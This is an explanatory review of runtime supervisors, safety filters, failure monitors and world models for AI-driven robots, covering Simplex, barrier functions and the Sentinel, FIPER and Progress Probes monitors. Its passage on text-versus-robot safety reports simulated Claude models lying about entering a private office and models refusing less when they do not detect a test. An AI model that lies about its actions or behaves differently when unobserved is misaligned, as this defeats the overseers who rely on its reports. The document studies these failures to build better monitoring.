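# Runtime supervision and learned world models for reliable AI-driven robots

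## AI-driven robots, their supervisors and their world models

An AI-driven robot's movements come from a model trained on data, whereas an older robot follows instructions that a programmer wrote for each motion. The trained robot can handle clutter, unfamiliar objects and requests in ordinary language. It can also fail in ways that nobody foresaw, so engineers use two technologies to limit the damage. A supervisor watches the robot while it works and can limit, replace or stop its actions. A world model is a learned model that predicts how the robot's surroundings will change if the robot takes a given action, which lets software reject a bad action before the robot takes it. Some supervisors now contain a world model and depend on its predictions. Their usefulness depends on whether anyone can tell, during operation, that the world model is still accurate.

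Most robots at work today are of the older, industrial kind, which repeat tasks such as spray-painting cars or assembling circuit boards. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) count around 5 million of them in use in *What “Safe Robot” Means*. Humanoid robots are far rarer, but their number is growing fast. About 2,500 shipped in 2024, and a forecast for 2026 puts shipments near 82,000.

### The control loop

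Both kinds of robot run the same loop. Cameras, laser scanners and joint sensors measure the situation, software chooses a command, motors carry it out, and the sensors measure the result. The software chooses a command a few times a second on some robots and hundreds of times a second on others.

A warehouse robot drives among people on foot at 2 m/s, somewhat faster than a brisk walk. At ten decisions a second, it travels 20 centimetres between decisions, and it needs more distance than that to stop. A robot arm that must place an object on a shelf without toppling a vase already there can move slowly, but its task is harder to judge. It has to touch the shelf but not the vase, which may be only a few centimetres from the point of contact.

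Many learned controllers choose several movements at once. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a Stanford doctoral thesis, describes a common arrangement in which the controller predicts a chunk of *h* future actions, the robot carries out the first *k*, and the controller then takes in new sensor data and predicts again. If *h* is 16, *k* is 8 and each action lasts 0.1 seconds, the arm moves for 0.8 seconds before the controller takes in new data. If a vase starts to tip during that time, the controller will not respond until the 0.8 seconds are over.

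### From written programs to learned policies

An engineer can read the code that makes a programmed robot's decisions. A welding arm on a car line moves through fixed positions, and the engineer can list all its possible faults: a part is missing, a gripper loses pressure, a joint sensor fails, or somebody steps inside the fence. For each fault, the engineer adds a check and a response, which is usually to stop the arm.

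A policy is the learned program that replaces this code and turns what the robot senses into actions. The literature review *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) writes it as *a* ~ π(· | *o*, *g*), where the action *a* is drawn from a probability distribution π that depends on the robot's observations so far, *o*, and its goal, *g*. In practice π is a neural network, a mathematical function with very many adjustable parameters. It is trained mostly by imitation. People steer a robot through a task many times, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the network produces similar actions from similar images. Nobody writes a rule about vases, so if the trained arm avoids them, it does so because the people in the demonstrations did.

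A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large policy that maps camera images and a written instruction directly to robot actions. Developers usually start from a network already trained on text and pictures from the internet, so a single VLA can attempt many different instructions. Agia judges that VLAs still cover a small fraction of the behaviours a general-purpose robot needs and fall well short of human reliability. Their performance varies with the shape and position of objects, the lighting, and the phrasing of the instruction. The engineer's list of faults misses such conditions because they are not faults in any component, and no one would think to list something like afternoon sun on a glazed vase.

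Like VLAs, general-purpose AI models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are now used to control robots. They take in text and images, and their developers did not build them for robots. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) note in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* that Astra has nonetheless beaten the best VLAs at manipulating objects. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested several levels of control, from direct motor commands to more abstract instructions, on a range of robots that included a real four-legged one.

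Language models are uneven at controlling robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a benchmark from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, each model practised five times on each of ten tasks with a simulated humanoid and then faced ten new scenes per task. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 scenes. In every navigation run, every model walked the robot to its goal without disturbing a package, but in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack. The task of carrying a box to a shelf resembles the job of the arm with the vase. A run succeeds if the box rests on the right shelf and the robot's hands are clear of it. The stated criterion covers only the box, so a high score would not show that a neighbouring vase was safe.

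### Distribution shift and silent failure

Training data cover some conditions densely, others thinly and most not at all. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a robot operates in and those in its training data. In the warehouse, the floor might be wet, or pallets might stand in what used to be an aisle. The arm might have to handle a clear glass vase when every vase in the demonstrations was opaque. Agia points out that even a change too slight for people to notice can take a policy outside the region where it is reliable, and that people can't determine where that region ends by inspecting the inner workings of a large network.

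Errors also compound. If the arm drifts a centimetre off the path that the demonstrators took, its camera shows a slightly unfamiliar view. The next action is then a little more likely to be wrong, and the view after that is even less familiar. The network keeps returning actions because it returns one for every input, even an unfamiliar one.

The result can be a silent failure, which Or describes as a system acting with high apparent confidence on a wrong, incomplete or physically impossible picture of the world. For example, the object slips from the gripper halfway to the shelf, but the arm still completes the movement, opens its fingers and withdraws. Every motor has worked correctly, and the software has logged no error. In other cases, Agia notes, a policy keeps producing the same output, so the robot stalls or drifts away from its task.

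Or describes how this could happen to a warehouse robot told to move to a certain pallet. Its map is out of date, or a pallet is hidden from its sensors, so the aisle looks clear and the policy proposes a shortcut. A check for harmful instructions passes it because fetching a pallet is harmless. The motor controller passes it too, because it treats the map as valid. Each component works as designed, but none is designed to check whether the map is reliable. The example is hypothetical, and Or heads a company in this field, but the sequence requires no unusual assumptions.

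Or's formal definition of silent failure is broader than the everyday sense of failure. It covers any action the system approves that is unsafe in the true state of the world, and any action it approves without enough evidence to determine whether it is safe. A robot that drives through an aisle it cannot see has therefore failed even if it happens to meet nobody. This standard is more useful for designing a supervisor, because the same robot could meet someone in the next aisle.

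Testing before deployment reduces such failures but doesn't eliminate them, partly because robots make so many movements. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day will make 100 mistakes a day. Confirming even a 99% success rate takes many trials. Suppose the arm places its object 300 times in a row without touching the vase. If its true failure rate were 1 in 100, it would still do this about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05), so the streak is fair evidence for a failure rate below 1% but poor evidence for a much lower one. The result also applies only to conditions like those in the trials.

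Agia objects to relying on tests and data because everyday places are open-ended and keep changing, so a deployed robot will sooner or later meet a situation that its policy handles badly, however much data it was trained on. Agia does not dispute that more data and better models widen the range of conditions a policy can manage. The thesis draws on the example of self-driving cars, where reliability in rare situations came from many mechanisms working around the learned model, not from the choice of model or the quantity of data alone.

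### Good answers in text, bad actions in a simulator

A further gap for general-purpose models is that developers have tested their safety mostly in writing. Bhamidipaty and colleagues, in work for a research fellowship at Anthropic, measured how far good results in writing carry over to a robot. In December 2026 they reported on the five latest generally available Claude models. They tested each model in six everyday scenarios, both as written hypotheticals and while it controlled a simulated robot in the same situations.

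The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text. When controlling a robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much worse. Haiku 5.5, a small model, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In 62 of 100, Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office despite "knowing or suspecting it did". Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to expose failures, and they warn that the figures do not reflect real-world rates. The two results are also examples picked from thirty combinations of model and scenario. They show that a model with a good record in text can behave dangerously when controlling a robot, but they do not show how often a robot in a home would do such things.

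The office result implies that a robot's account of what it did will sometimes be false, so a supervisor that relies on that account also needs its own sensor records.

Other experiments support the general finding but differ on which models it applies to. *SayDo* (2026) tested six leading models on eleven tasks, each in six settings that varied how the model was embodied. The rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% when the models controlled a simulated robot, but the whole increase came from the three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In the Anthropic study, the Claude models also got worse, although they are not open-weight. The results may differ because *SayDo* kept the information about the hazard the same across settings, whereas many of the Claude failures began with a model misreading the scene.

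*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) likewise found that models that learned to refuse requests in text do not always refuse them when controlling a robot. Its evidence is thinner, because it used one wording per task and few runs per condition, and a language model judged the simulated runs. It probably understates the problem in one respect, because models tend to refuse more when they detect a test and so could refuse less often outside the laboratory.

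### One pass through the loop

The simplest supervisor is a person who can switch the robot off. In an exercise that Anthropic described in November 2025, a team told a robot dog to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, without noticing that a table full of people was less than five metres away. The robot followed the command until the event's organiser grabbed it and switched it off. Nobody can supervise a fleet of robots this way when each one makes ten decisions a second all day, so engineers automate the job and divide it among several parts.

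The term supervisor covers everything that watches a robot during operation and can limit, replace or stop its actions. A monitor is the part that detects trouble and raises an alarm but does not act. A safety filter checks each proposed action and replaces or corrects the unsafe ones. A fallback is the simpler behaviour that takes over after an intervention, such as slowing, stopping or retracting. At the exercise with the robot dog, the organiser served as the monitor by watching the robot, and the power switch was the fallback. A safety filter might have caught the command before the first step, but the robot had none.

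A world model can serve any of these parts. A camera image contains hundreds of thousands of numbers or more, too many to predict one by one at speed, so many world models first compress what the robot senses into a compact list of numbers called the latent state. The model predicts the next latent state from the current one and a proposed action. It can then use each prediction as the starting point for the next, producing a chain of predictions called a rollout. Researchers also use "rollout" to mean one complete run of a task by a policy, and usually only the context shows which meaning is intended.

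Suppose the arm is holding a mug 20 centimetres from the shelf, with the vase just to the left of the free space. The world model compresses readings from the cameras and joint sensors into a latent state. The policy proposes a chunk of actions that swings the mug in from the left. Before any commands reach the motors, the world model computes a rollout for that chunk, in which the gripper catches the rim of the vase. The safety filter rejects the chunk and substitutes a path from the right. The motors carry out the first few actions, and the loop repeats with new readings.

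The monitor runs in parallel and tracks the task over many passes. If the mug has not moved closer to the shelf for several seconds, the monitor raises an alarm, and the fallback slowly moves the arm back along the path it took.

In the warehouse, the same parts have less time to act. The world model predicts where the people nearby will be over the next second or two, the filter caps the robot's speed accordingly, and the fallback is to brake. If the model predicts that a worker will keep walking but the worker turns back, the filter may approve a speed that leaves too little room to stop.

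A supervisor can work without a world model. A filter that brakes whenever a laser scanner measures an obstacle within a set distance needs no learned prediction, but it cannot anticipate a worker stepping out from behind a rack. A world model can predict some such events, but the supervisor then depends on a model that is also learned from data and vulnerable to distribution shift. The policy and the world model may even fail together for the same reason. If neither was trained on clear glass, the policy may reach straight through the space where a clear glass vase stands while the world model predicts an empty path. A filter that relies on this prediction will allow the movement, and the error can first be detected in the next camera image, when the vase is already falling.

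## Supervisors that can overrule a robot

A policy and a world model trained on similar data can miss the same glass vase. Engineers can avoid this shared weakness by building the supervisor without learned parts, and Simplex is the best-known design of this kind. It combines a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify, a simpler controller that engineers have verified, and a rule that switches to the verified controller when the unverified one is about to cause harm. Simplex is a form of runtime assurance, the general term for systems that check and correct an unverified controller while a machine operates.

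### A trusted controller in reserve

One such system saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its ground-collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

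The unverified controller in this case was a human pilot, and the system needed no model of how he flew. It compared the aircraft's predicted recovery path with a map of the terrain. In a robot, the policy takes the pilot's place, and the fallback might simply be braking. Developers can retrain the policy without verifying the supervisor again. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses Simplex as its basis for protecting learned systems in operation, because realistic ones cannot yet be completely verified.

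A supervisor protects the robot only while its verified controller and decision rule keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that both must execute in every control cycle. If they share a computer with the policy, an operating system crash disables the protection along with the policy.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

A decision rule that switches only when the robot reaches a forbidden state, such as touching a person, switches too late. Switching just before that state can also be too late, because a moving machine has momentum. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car is not yet in a forbidden state because it has not hit anything, but no driver could stop it in time.

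The rule therefore needs a second, smaller set of states. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety constraint, and recoverable if the trusted controller can keep the machine in recoverable states from there on. For a robot heading straight at a rack, the state consists of its distance *d* from the rack and its speed *v*. Every state with *d* above zero is admissible. If the robot can brake at a rate *a*, only states with *d* ≥ *v*²/(2*a*) are recoverable. A robot moving at 2 m/s that can brake at 1.5 m/s² must therefore be at least 1.33 metres from the rack.

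At each decision, the supervisor uses a model of the robot's motion to predict the state that the policy's proposed action would lead to. If that state is recoverable, the action goes ahead. If not, the trusted controller takes over at once. The robot starts in a recoverable state and, provided that the motion model is right, this rule keeps it in one, so the trusted controller can always recover the robot when it takes over.

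Engineers can map the recoverable set in advance or test each state as it arises. Mapping the set in advance leaves little to compute during operation, but for complicated machines the mapped set tends to be much smaller than the true one. To test states as they arise, the supervisor simulates the fallback from the predicted next state and accepts the action if the simulation ends somewhere known to be safe, such as at a standstill. According to Hobbs and colleagues, this copes better with changing surroundings, but noise and model errors can distort the simulation more as the manoeuvre gets longer.

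Testing during operation also removes the need to verify the backup controller in advance, as Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. A backup that sometimes proposes an unsafe manoeuvre is acceptable if the supervisor checks each manoeuvre and keeps the last one that passed. Their case studies include simulated groups of F-16s in which neural networks sometimes issue unsafe commands, yet the aircraft provably never collide.

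Switching too early also causes problems. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up by the F-16 system would probably lead pilots to turn it off. The developers therefore ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. They also measured when pilots felt they had to pull up, and designed the system to wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before a recovery could no longer clear the ground.

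The supervisor also needs a rule for when to return control to the learned controller. If it returns control as soon as the danger passes, the two controllers can alternate rapidly and wear out the motors. The mobile robot in *Vision-based Goal-Reaching Control for Mobile Robots Using a Hierarchical Learning Framework* (2026) avoids this by going to an inspection site after it brakes and never resuming its task automatically. *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (2026) lets a 6,000 kg robot switch back, but only after the recovery controller has regained the progress lost to a bad learned action.

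### When the model of motion is slightly wrong

A test on a real robot shows how much a supervisor depends on its model of the robot's motion. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) built a Simplex supervisor for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. They mapped the recoverable set in advance, and the supervisor decided every 50 milliseconds whether to overrule the main controller. To make it intervene, they reversed the main controller's steering commands.

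In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the safety analysis, looking one step ahead was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. On the real robot, the one-step rule failed with every trusted controller tested, with deviations of up to 11.4 metres. The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond. Looking half a second ahead worked with either of two trusted controllers alone, but not when the supervisor could switch between them. Only a look-ahead of 0.75 seconds kept the robot within 0.69 metres in every test, but it also made the supervisor intervene earlier.

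The same supervisor, with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, then oversaw a neural network trained to imitate a human driver. In three runs on an urban test track, the robot stayed within 42 centimetres of its path, and the supervisor intervened briefly about once per run. This is encouraging, but three runs are too few to detect any but frequent failures. The look-ahead also came from trial and error on this robot, and a different floor or a heavier load might require a different value.

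### Rules with deadlines

Some dangers are easier to express as a rule with a time limit. For example, a rule might say that whenever a person is within 2 metres, the robot must slow to 1 m/s within half a second. A rule monitor starts a timer when the person crosses the 2-metre line and raises an alarm if the robot has not slowed to 1 m/s before the half-second ends. In signal temporal logic, a notation for such rules, this is written G(*d* < 2 → F[0, 0.5] *v* ≤ 1), where G means "at all times" and F[0, 0.5] means "at some moment in the next half-second".

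A rule of this kind doesn't need access to the policy's internals. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) describes a monitor for a VLA that drives a car. The monitor checks that the planned path agrees with the navigation command, with special handling at junctions, and that the car has not stalled. If either check fails, a conservative controller takes over. The stall check can catch a policy that has silently stopped making progress, which a distance check would miss because a stationary car can stay clear of obstacles.

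For each condition, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) asks engineers to specify the signal, how often it updates, the threshold, the response and the response's deadline. The update rate and the deadline matter as much as the threshold, because a monitor that reads an outdated position can raise the alarm too late even if its rule is correct. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that the time a monitor spends on diagnosis may cause the collision it is meant to prevent.

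### Safety filters for known physics

Simplex replaces the policy's entire command. A safety filter can instead make the smallest change that keeps the robot safe, often calculated with a control barrier function. Engineers choose a function *h* that measures the safety margin and is positive while the robot is safe. The filter then enforces d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*), where α(*h*) is zero when the margin is zero and increases with the margin. This lets the margin shrink quickly while it is large, but more and more slowly as it nears zero.

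Suppose *h* is the distance to a rack and α(*h*) is 0.75 × *h* per second. The robot may then approach at up to 2 m/s when it is 2.67 metres away, 1 m/s at 1.33 metres and 0.5 m/s at 0.67 metres. If the policy commands 1.8 m/s at 1.33 metres, the filter reduces it to 1 m/s. A command of 0.8 m/s at the same distance passes unchanged.

The factor of 0.75 is chosen to suit the assumed brakes. With a factor of 1, the robot could keep going at 2 m/s until it was 2 metres away, but it would then have to brake at 2 m/s², which is more than those brakes can deliver. Jäger and colleagues say that finding a barrier function that respects the limits of the motors is still an open problem for machines with more complicated motion. They add that the filter may find no permissible command when constraints conflict, and that small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set can switch the constraint on and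 off rapidly. Hobbs and colleagues, by contrast, say these filters produce smoother commands than Simplex does. Both can be right, because the smoothness depends on a steady estimate of the robot's state.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability gives each state a safety value, which is the worst safety margin the robot will meet from there if it acts as safely as it can. A robot moving at 2 m/s towards a rack 1.2 metres away has a margin of 1.2 metres now, but it needs 1.33 metres to stop, even with full braking at 1.5 m/s². If it can only brake, its safety value is −0.13 metres, and a negative value means that a collision is already unavoidable. In discrete steps, the calculation is *V*(*x*) = min{*h*(*x*), max *V*(*x*′)}, where *h*(*x*) is the current margin and the maximum is over every next state *x*′ the robot can reach. The states with a value of zero or more form the largest possible recoverable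 set, because the calculation considers every action rather than one chosen fallback.

The standard method computes these values on a grid, which becomes impossible for complicated robots. With 100 grid points per variable, a simple car described by its position and heading needs a million cells. A six-jointed arm, with six angles and six speeds, would need 10²⁴. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses the grid solution for the simple car as the correct answer when evaluating a filter learned inside a world model.

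### Amazon's proposed supervisor

Warehouse robots have comparatively simple physics but complicated surroundings. In *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, presented at a workshop, Negri (2026) of Amazon Robotics describes a supervisor for them. The robots carry goods at up to 2 m/s among people, and a neural network combines data from their laser scanners and cameras. Negri's baseline robot can only continue normally or make an emergency stop, and it cannot detect unfamiliar inputs.

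Negri used System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding hazards that can arise even when every component works. The analysis starts from losses, such as an injured worker, and works back to the commands that could lead to them. A stop command can be missing, come too late or last too long, and a command to resume can come while a person is still close. The next step is to find what could cause each unsafe command.

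Several of these causes involve no broken part. In one scenario, workers wear yellow vests that do not match the training data, so the network may misidentify a person with high confidence. In another, the lighting shifts from warm to cooler white over three months, and accuracy falls from 98.2% to 91.7% without triggering an alarm. In a third, 50 robots share a system designed for 20, and the delay rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds. In a fourth, with 15 people and eight robots nearby, every component meets its specification, but the delays add up to 116 milliseconds.

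The proposed supervisor has three parts. A monitor checks for unfamiliar inputs, drift, delays and failing sensors. A state predictor runs a virtual model of the situation to assess upcoming risks. A decision engine chooses a graduated response, which can be to change the operating mode, reduce speed or make an emergency stop. Negri also refers to four levels of response but doesn't list them. Eight requirements set the targets for the supervisor.

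| What the system must do | Target |
|---|---|
| Issue a stop command after detecting a person within braking distance | Within 100 ms in 95% of cases and 150 ms in all |
| Detect hazards | At least 98% across 50,000 scenarios |
| Slow down after unfamiliar input, drift or sensor degradation | To 0.5 m/s or less within 2 seconds |
| Keep detecting people when one type of sensor fails | At least 99% of failure scenarios |
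| Intervene effectively | At least 95% successful, with new hazards in under 2% |
| Deliver safety commands | Acknowledgement within 10 ms, up to three resends, all delivered within 50 ms |
| Track the robot's own position | Error below 0.2 m in 99% of cases |
| Keep human operators informed | Live indicators, and an investigation within 24 hours if one worsens by more than 5% |

Some of these targets leave considerable room for harm. A 98% detection rate permits 1,000 misses in 50,000 scenarios. A robot that takes the full two seconds to slow down could travel almost 4 metres in that time. Negri also assigns hazard detection to the robot's existing neural network, so the supervisor will miss any hazard that network misses.

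The design is a proposal. Negri reports that it satisfies all eight requirements, meaning that some part of the design addresses each one, not that robots have met the targets. In March 2026 the analysis and simulation were still under way, and Amazon had yet to schedule a 30-day pilot with ten robots and a longer trial with 120. No results from either appear to have come out by early December. Meanwhile, Amazon's robots are changing, and Dent (2026) reports in *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous* that the upgraded Proteus takes commands in plain language.

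Graduated responses could also save time. Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute, worked with Hitachi to develop a comparable risk monitor for warehouse robots. The predicted saving, again not a field result, is 20% of movement time where people and robots move in similar directions.

### How much room a robot needs

The delays in Negri's scenarios lengthen a robot's stopping distance. A robot moving at speed *v* travels *v* × *t* during a delay *t* and then *v*²/(2*a*) while braking at a rate *a*. Negri gives no braking rate, so the 1.5 m/s² used here is an assumption. The walking speed of 1.4 m/s, for a person who heads towards the robot and does not stop, is also an assumption.

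| Robot's speed | Delay | Robot's stopping distance | Distance the person walks meanwhile | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 100 ms | 1.53 m | 2.01 m | 3.5 m |
| 2 m/s | 180 ms | 1.69 m | 2.12 m | 3.8 m |
| 1 m/s | 100 ms | 0.43 m | 1.07 m | 1.5 m |

While the robot brakes from 2 m/s, the person approaching it covers more ground than it does. One of Negri's constraints requires each robot to stay farther from people than its braking distance. If that distance leaves out the person's movement, a robot travelling at 2 m/s with a delay of 100 milliseconds satisfies the rule with a gap of 1.6 metres. But it would hit the person about half a second later, still moving at 1.4 m/s.

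Another constraint, which limits the robot to 1 m/s within 2 metres of a person, works better because the robot needs a gap of only 1.5 metres at that speed. But a robot travelling at 2 m/s must detect an approaching person about 4.3 metres away to slow to 1 m/s by the time the gap is 2 metres.

Or's method adds a fixed safety margin to the stopping distance and subtracts the possible measurement error from the available distance. In Or's example, a robot at 1.2 m/s needs 0.95 metres, but a partly blocked view leaves only 0.8 metres it can rely on. The supervisor should therefore refuse the movement.

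### What the supervisor must already know

All these calculations start from a position, a speed and a distance, which software can fail to supply. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a crash in Arizona in March 2018, when an Uber self-driving car killed a woman walking a bicycle. The car first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never settled on a path for her. A reachability calculation would not have helped, because it requires an estimate of where she was heading.

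Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that checking actions against a faulty model of the world does no good. The problem is manageable when ordinary instruments can measure everything that matters, as with a drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace. But a robot among people usually needs machine learning to interpret its camera images. Its designers can add a second, independently built perception system, but Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to prove that the two will fail independently, because some scenes are hard for any system.

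The model of motion is the other weak point. The table above assumes that the brakes always deliver 1.5 m/s². If a spill halves that deceleration, the robot needs 2.87 metres to stop from 2 m/s instead of 1.53, and a laser scanner that measures only distances cannot detect the wet floor.

The arm at the shelf has a harder problem. If it must move a bag of flour past the vase, no short equation predicts how the bag will sag, and the camera supplies only pixels, not the bag's shape and weight. The list of things to protect also grows with the robot's range of tasks. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) suggests that a robot able to attempt almost anything may need a supervisor that can recognize an equally broad range of dangers, which a fixed set of equations for braking and joint angles cannot do.

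## Detecting when a learned policy is failing

A robot arm carrying a bag of flour past a vase can fail in ways that no set of equations covers, but its data often show signs of trouble. The policy may change its plan from one moment to the next, or the camera may show a scene unlike any in the training data. Some monitors use a world model to predict trouble. Simpler ones use only the robot's past observations and actions, and signals from inside its policy.

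### A score, a threshold and a detection time

At each step *t*, the monitor computes a score *s*(*t*) from everything the robot has sensed and done so far. A higher score means the run looks less like a successful one. The alarm goes off when the score first exceeds a threshold γ. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) defines this detection time as *T* = min{*t* : *s*(*t*) > γ}, which is infinite if the score never exceeds the threshold.

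The false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs in which the alarm goes off at any step, and the detection rate is the share of failed runs in which it does. A lower threshold catches more failures and catches them earlier, but it also interrupts more runs that would have succeeded. Accuracy and speed are each easy to achieve alone. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) points out that a monitor could have a perfect detection time by flagging every run at its first step, or be highly accurate by waiting until the last step, when it is too late to prevent the failure.

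Detection counts usually include late alarms. If a vase falls after eight seconds and the alarm goes off after twelve, the failure still counts as detected. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) mark when each mistake becomes apparent, or when a human operator would have taken over, and count a detection only if the alarm comes by then.

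### Comparing successive plans

When a policy plans 16 actions but carries out only eight before planning again, the last eight actions of the first plan cover the same stretch of time as the first eight of the second. If the policy is working well, the two plans should roughly agree over that stretch. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduces a monitor called Sentinel built around this idea.

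Sentinel samples many plans at each decision and measures the statistical distance between one set of plans and the next. Comparing single plans would raise many false alarms, because a policy may choose at random between equally good options, such as passing the vase on the left or on the right. If half the plans go left and half go right both times, the distance is close to zero, but it is large if the mixture changes sharply. Sentinel adds up these distances over the whole run, so slight but persistent jitter can also set off the alarm.

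A policy can also fail while its successive plans agree, for example by placing the mug on the wrong shelf or by stopping altogether. In tests dominated by such failures, the consistency score detected only 44% of them. Sentinel therefore has a second detector, a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. It uses the video so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit to assess whether the robot is still making progress. Together, the two detectors detected 93% of the failures, with a 7% increase in the false-alarm rate.

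The model needs video to judge whether a run has failed. When GPT-4o, the model used in some of these tests, was given only a single image, it classified every run as a failure, including the successful ones. It also took 14 seconds on average to answer a question about a video. That delay may be acceptable when an arm has stalled, but not when a vase is tipping over. Newer models are faster, though still slow for a robot. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) measured 2.3 seconds per judgement for a smaller model running on their own hardware.

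Sentinel's test on a real robot covered ten successful and ten failed runs of a chair-pushing task. The consistency score detected eight of the failures and the vision-language model detected nine. Together they detected all ten, with one false alarm.

Later comparisons have been less favourable to the consistency score. Römer and colleagues found that adding up scores over a run can improve accuracy but delays detection considerably. Failed runs usually last longer than successful ones, so their totals grow larger even if no single moment is unusual. A monitor that relies on this difference detects failures mainly by how long the run lasts.

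### Unfamiliar views and uncertain actions

An unfamiliar scene alone is a poor sign of failure, because a policy can often cope with it. Agia and colleagues tested three monitors that scored how much the camera images differed from those of earlier successful runs. When the researchers changed the size of a box that two robots had to close, all three monitors flagged every run, although the policy succeeded in 41% of them.

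Römer and colleagues therefore designed FIPER, which raises an alarm only if the scene is unfamiliar and the policy's actions are also uncertain. FIPER measures unfamiliarity with two neural networks. The first has fixed random parameters, so it turns each observation into an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers. The researchers train the second to reproduce those lists for observations from successful runs. The two outputs nearly match on similar observations but differ more on unfamiliar ones, so FIPER uses the difference as its unfamiliarity score. Both networks receive the policy's internal encoding of the image, so the score reflects differences that could affect the policy's behaviour.

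To measure uncertainty, FIPER samples many plans, divides the range of possible positions into bins and calculates the entropy of the plans' distribution across them. Entropy is low when the plans fall into a few bins. If 20 plans split evenly between a bin on the left of the vase and one on the right, the entropy is 1 bit, compared with 4.3 bits if each plan falls into a different bin. Variance would be misleading here because two tight groups far apart can have a higher variance than plans scattered across the middle.

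FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent steps so that a single odd image doesn't set off the alarm. The tests covered five tasks, including folding a rope and stacking blocks, under normal and altered conditions. One version caught 91% of failures, on average 30% of the way through the time allowed, but it also flagged 35% of successful runs. A version with a stricter threshold caught 72% of failures and flagged 16% of successes. When either signal alone could raise the alarm, the stricter version caught 98% of failures but flagged 82% of successes, too many for the robot to be of much use.

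Because FIPER requires both signals to raise an alarm, it can miss failures when the policy's uncertainty is low. If the policy's plans all move the arm through the space where a clear glass vase stands, the plans agree with one another, so the uncertainty score stays low and FIPER raises no alarm, however unfamiliar the scene is.

### Estimating progress from the policy's activations

Sampling many plans takes computing time, especially with a large VLA. In October 2026, Bhardwaj and colleagues introduced Progress Probes, which instead use the VLA's activations, the numbers its layers already compute when processing an image and an instruction. The probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers to estimate how much of the task remains.

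Training the probe requires only successful runs, without hand labeling. The remaining share is 1 at the start of a run, 0.5 halfway through and 0 at the end, so software can calculate it from the run's timestamps. During operation, the monitor calculates a score by taking the probe's estimate and subtracting the share that should remain after *t* seconds, 1 − *t*/μ, where μ is the average length of a successful run. If μ is 20 seconds, a quarter of the task should remain after 15 seconds. If the arm has dropped the mug and the probe estimates that 0.6 remains, the score is 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35.

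The score also rises with time alone. After 30 seconds, the expected share is −0.5, so even a robot that has nearly finished gets a score above 0.5. The monitor may therefore flag a run that is merely slow.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the probe on 600 simulated runs of the VLA π0.5, half of which failed. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it had caught 19% of the failures by the halfway point of the run, 54% by three-quarters and 64% by the end. On average, the alarm came 60% of the way through the run. The probe takes 0.026 milliseconds per check, compared with 550 milliseconds for Robometer, a vision-language model built to judge robots' progress from video.

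The probe's results on a real arm varied widely between tasks. The researchers measured performance with AUROC, here the probability that a moment after a failure gets a higher score than a normal moment, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probe reached 0.92 when the arm moved an open bag of candy but only 0.26 when it poured coffee beans. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a few spilled beans are too small in the image to change the activations much. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the probe's score of 0.84 on the coffee beans when they trained it only on other tasks. Each task had just 20 test runs, so the figures for single tasks are rough.

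### Learning from unlabelled recordings

Robot developers typically have many hours of recordings but few in which someone has marked the failures. *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that learns from both labelled and unlabelled recordings. The researchers first trained it on 25 hours of unlabelled recordings covering 12 tasks and two types of robot.

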